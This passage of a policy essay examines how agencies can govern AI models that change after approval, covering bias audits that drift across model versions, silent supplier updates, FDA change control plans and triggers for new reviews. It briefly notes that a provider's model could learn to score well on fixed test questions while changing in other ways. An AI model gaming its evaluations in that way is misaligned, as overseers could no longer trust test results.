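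Staged approval can make a product worse by discouraging updates. Under current European rules, an update to an AI medical device may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues explain that manufacturers therefore often sell a model that they never update, even though it gradually becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

This is a strong objection to approving every release, but a weaker one to approving each expansion of use. An agency can restore yesterday's software in minutes, but it can't as easily undo decisions the software has already influenced. Australians were still winning compensation for Robodebt in 2026, more than six years after the government stopped raising the debts. Legal powers, staffing and appeals also change much more slowly than code. The agency could therefore approve a use for a stated group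 of people and number of cases, and let developers release changes within tested limits.

### Supplier updates void an earlier approval

An agency can keep to tested limits only if it knows when the model has changed, and it may not know this if the model runs on the supplier's computers. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups, and how much. The founders differed only in name and university, so differences in how the models treated them revealed bias.

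In September 2025, a year after the first audit, only one of its four models was still available through the same route. Providers had retired two and withdrawn another. The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still gave more to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly.

DeepSeek's replacement model shows why an agency can't assume an old result still holds when the model changes. When the earlier model invested, it gave founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders. The new model cut that gap to about €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor relying on the old result would have looked for bias in the amounts invested rather than in the choice of whom to fund.

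The direction of the bias held, with elite founders receiving more in all 16 runs that Facchini compared. An old audit is therefore still useful as a warning, even if its figures are out of date. The study used a single invented investment task, and Facchini repeated the test only once for each 2026 model. Three of the six models tested again after five weeks showed no clear change. But the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of retirements and other changes, while New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

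Agencies can't easily check which version of a model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that seven published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the provider had tested. One DeepSeek product name covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Where an agency buys a model can matter too, because Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that are absent when a customer buys the same model directly from OpenAI.

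When the Veterans Affairs inspector general examined the two chat tools, neither could search the web. The Veterans Health Administration later reported that web search was on in Copilot Chat. Under the same name, the product could now draw on outside pages that the original review had not considered.

The objection is therefore correct about approvals that name a product and then run for a fixed period. The agency's contract could require advance notice of model changes, a version number with every response and the right to run its own tests. The agency needs the right to test in writing because, by Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader terms that could prevent it. An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

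*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically checking each update against the customer's own safety and performance standards. An update that fails stays blocked until someone reviews it. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available in the meantime.

### What should trigger a new review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a method for products that change after approval. Under a law of 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current advice for devices that use AI. The plan has three parts:

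| Part | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes it intends to make |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests and pass marks for each change, and the steps for releasing it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the tests control the risks |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, provided each one passes its tests. It might retrain the model on data from new patients of the same kind, or make it work with another brand of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan, or a new version that fails its tests, will probably need a new authorisation before release. The FDA can seize devices that depart from their plans. Plans are optional, according to FDA's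 *Final Guidance* (2025), so a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change.

For example, the developers of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated its model under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developers had to check that the update did not perform worse for particular patient groups.

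The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Freyer and colleagues point out a more basic limit, that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer can foresee. It would not fit a system that learns continuously in unpredictable ways.

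Abraham and Bucknall would add requirements triggered by changes after a model's release. A large change in capability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full new evaluation, and a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documents. Providers would also have to disclose changes to the parts around the model, such as its instructions, filters and tools. The proposed numerical thresholds are only examples. A provider could also learn to do well on a fixed set of test questions while its model changed in other ways.

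All these triggers concern the product, but an agency also needs some for itself. Suppose an update to the benefits model raises the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags from 4 to 5 per cent. A tester might call that a minor change. It would produce 95 more flags a month, and an agency with exactly enough caseworkers for 830 would start to build a backlog. The agency could combine both kinds of trigger in a plan of its own:

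| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model for the same task | Repeat the original tests, and continue if it passes |
| The supplier replaces the model or adds a tool such as web search | Repeat the tests, then return to stage 2 for a short period |
| Results on a fixed monthly test leave the agreed range | Restore the earlier version, or return to stage 2, and investigate |
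| Flags exceed the reviewers' capacity, for any reason | Reduce the number of claims until staffing catches up |
| The agency wants to cover new people or a new kind of decision | Hold a new review, including legal advice |

ICE has taken a much looser approach to a planned face-scanning app for local police. Its privacy office accepted a short privacy analysis for three years unless the collection or use of personal information changed, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Switching to a less accurate matching model might not count as such a change, and neither would losing the staff who handle complaints.

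### A trial of the two gates

A comparative trial could replace the invented figures in the calculation with real ones. Agencies would randomly assign projects that had passed model evaluation to two groups. One group would go ahead on that result alone, and the other would also have to pass an institutional review. A year later, assessors who didn't know which group each project was in would count the deployments that had gone badly, using a definition fixed in advance that might include decisions reversed on appeal, overdue reviews, serious errors and forced withdrawals. The researchers would also record the cost of the reviews, the length of delays and the benefits people missed while they waited.

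No one can observe whether a stopped project would have succeeded, so this design alone would not reveal how many stops were wrong. To find out, the researchers could have reviewers rate the first group too and seal the ratings until the year was over. They would then see how many poorly rated projects went well and how many highly rated ones failed. Two teams could rate the same projects separately to show whether a rating depends on who gives it. Sealed ratings would be acceptable only for systems whose mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, and a reviewer who found that a system had no legal basis would have to report it immediately.

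There may be too few projects for a trial. With the figures used earlier, 30 of every 100 deployments go badly without a review. A review that catches 80 per cent of the unready institutions would cut this to 6, and a trial with about 40 projects in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A review that only just pays for itself would cut it to about 19, and the trial would need roughly 220 projects in each group for the same chance. The larger trial would need almost as many projects as there are high-impact uses in the US federal inventory for 2025, so researchers would probably have to combine several countries or include systems with less serious effects.
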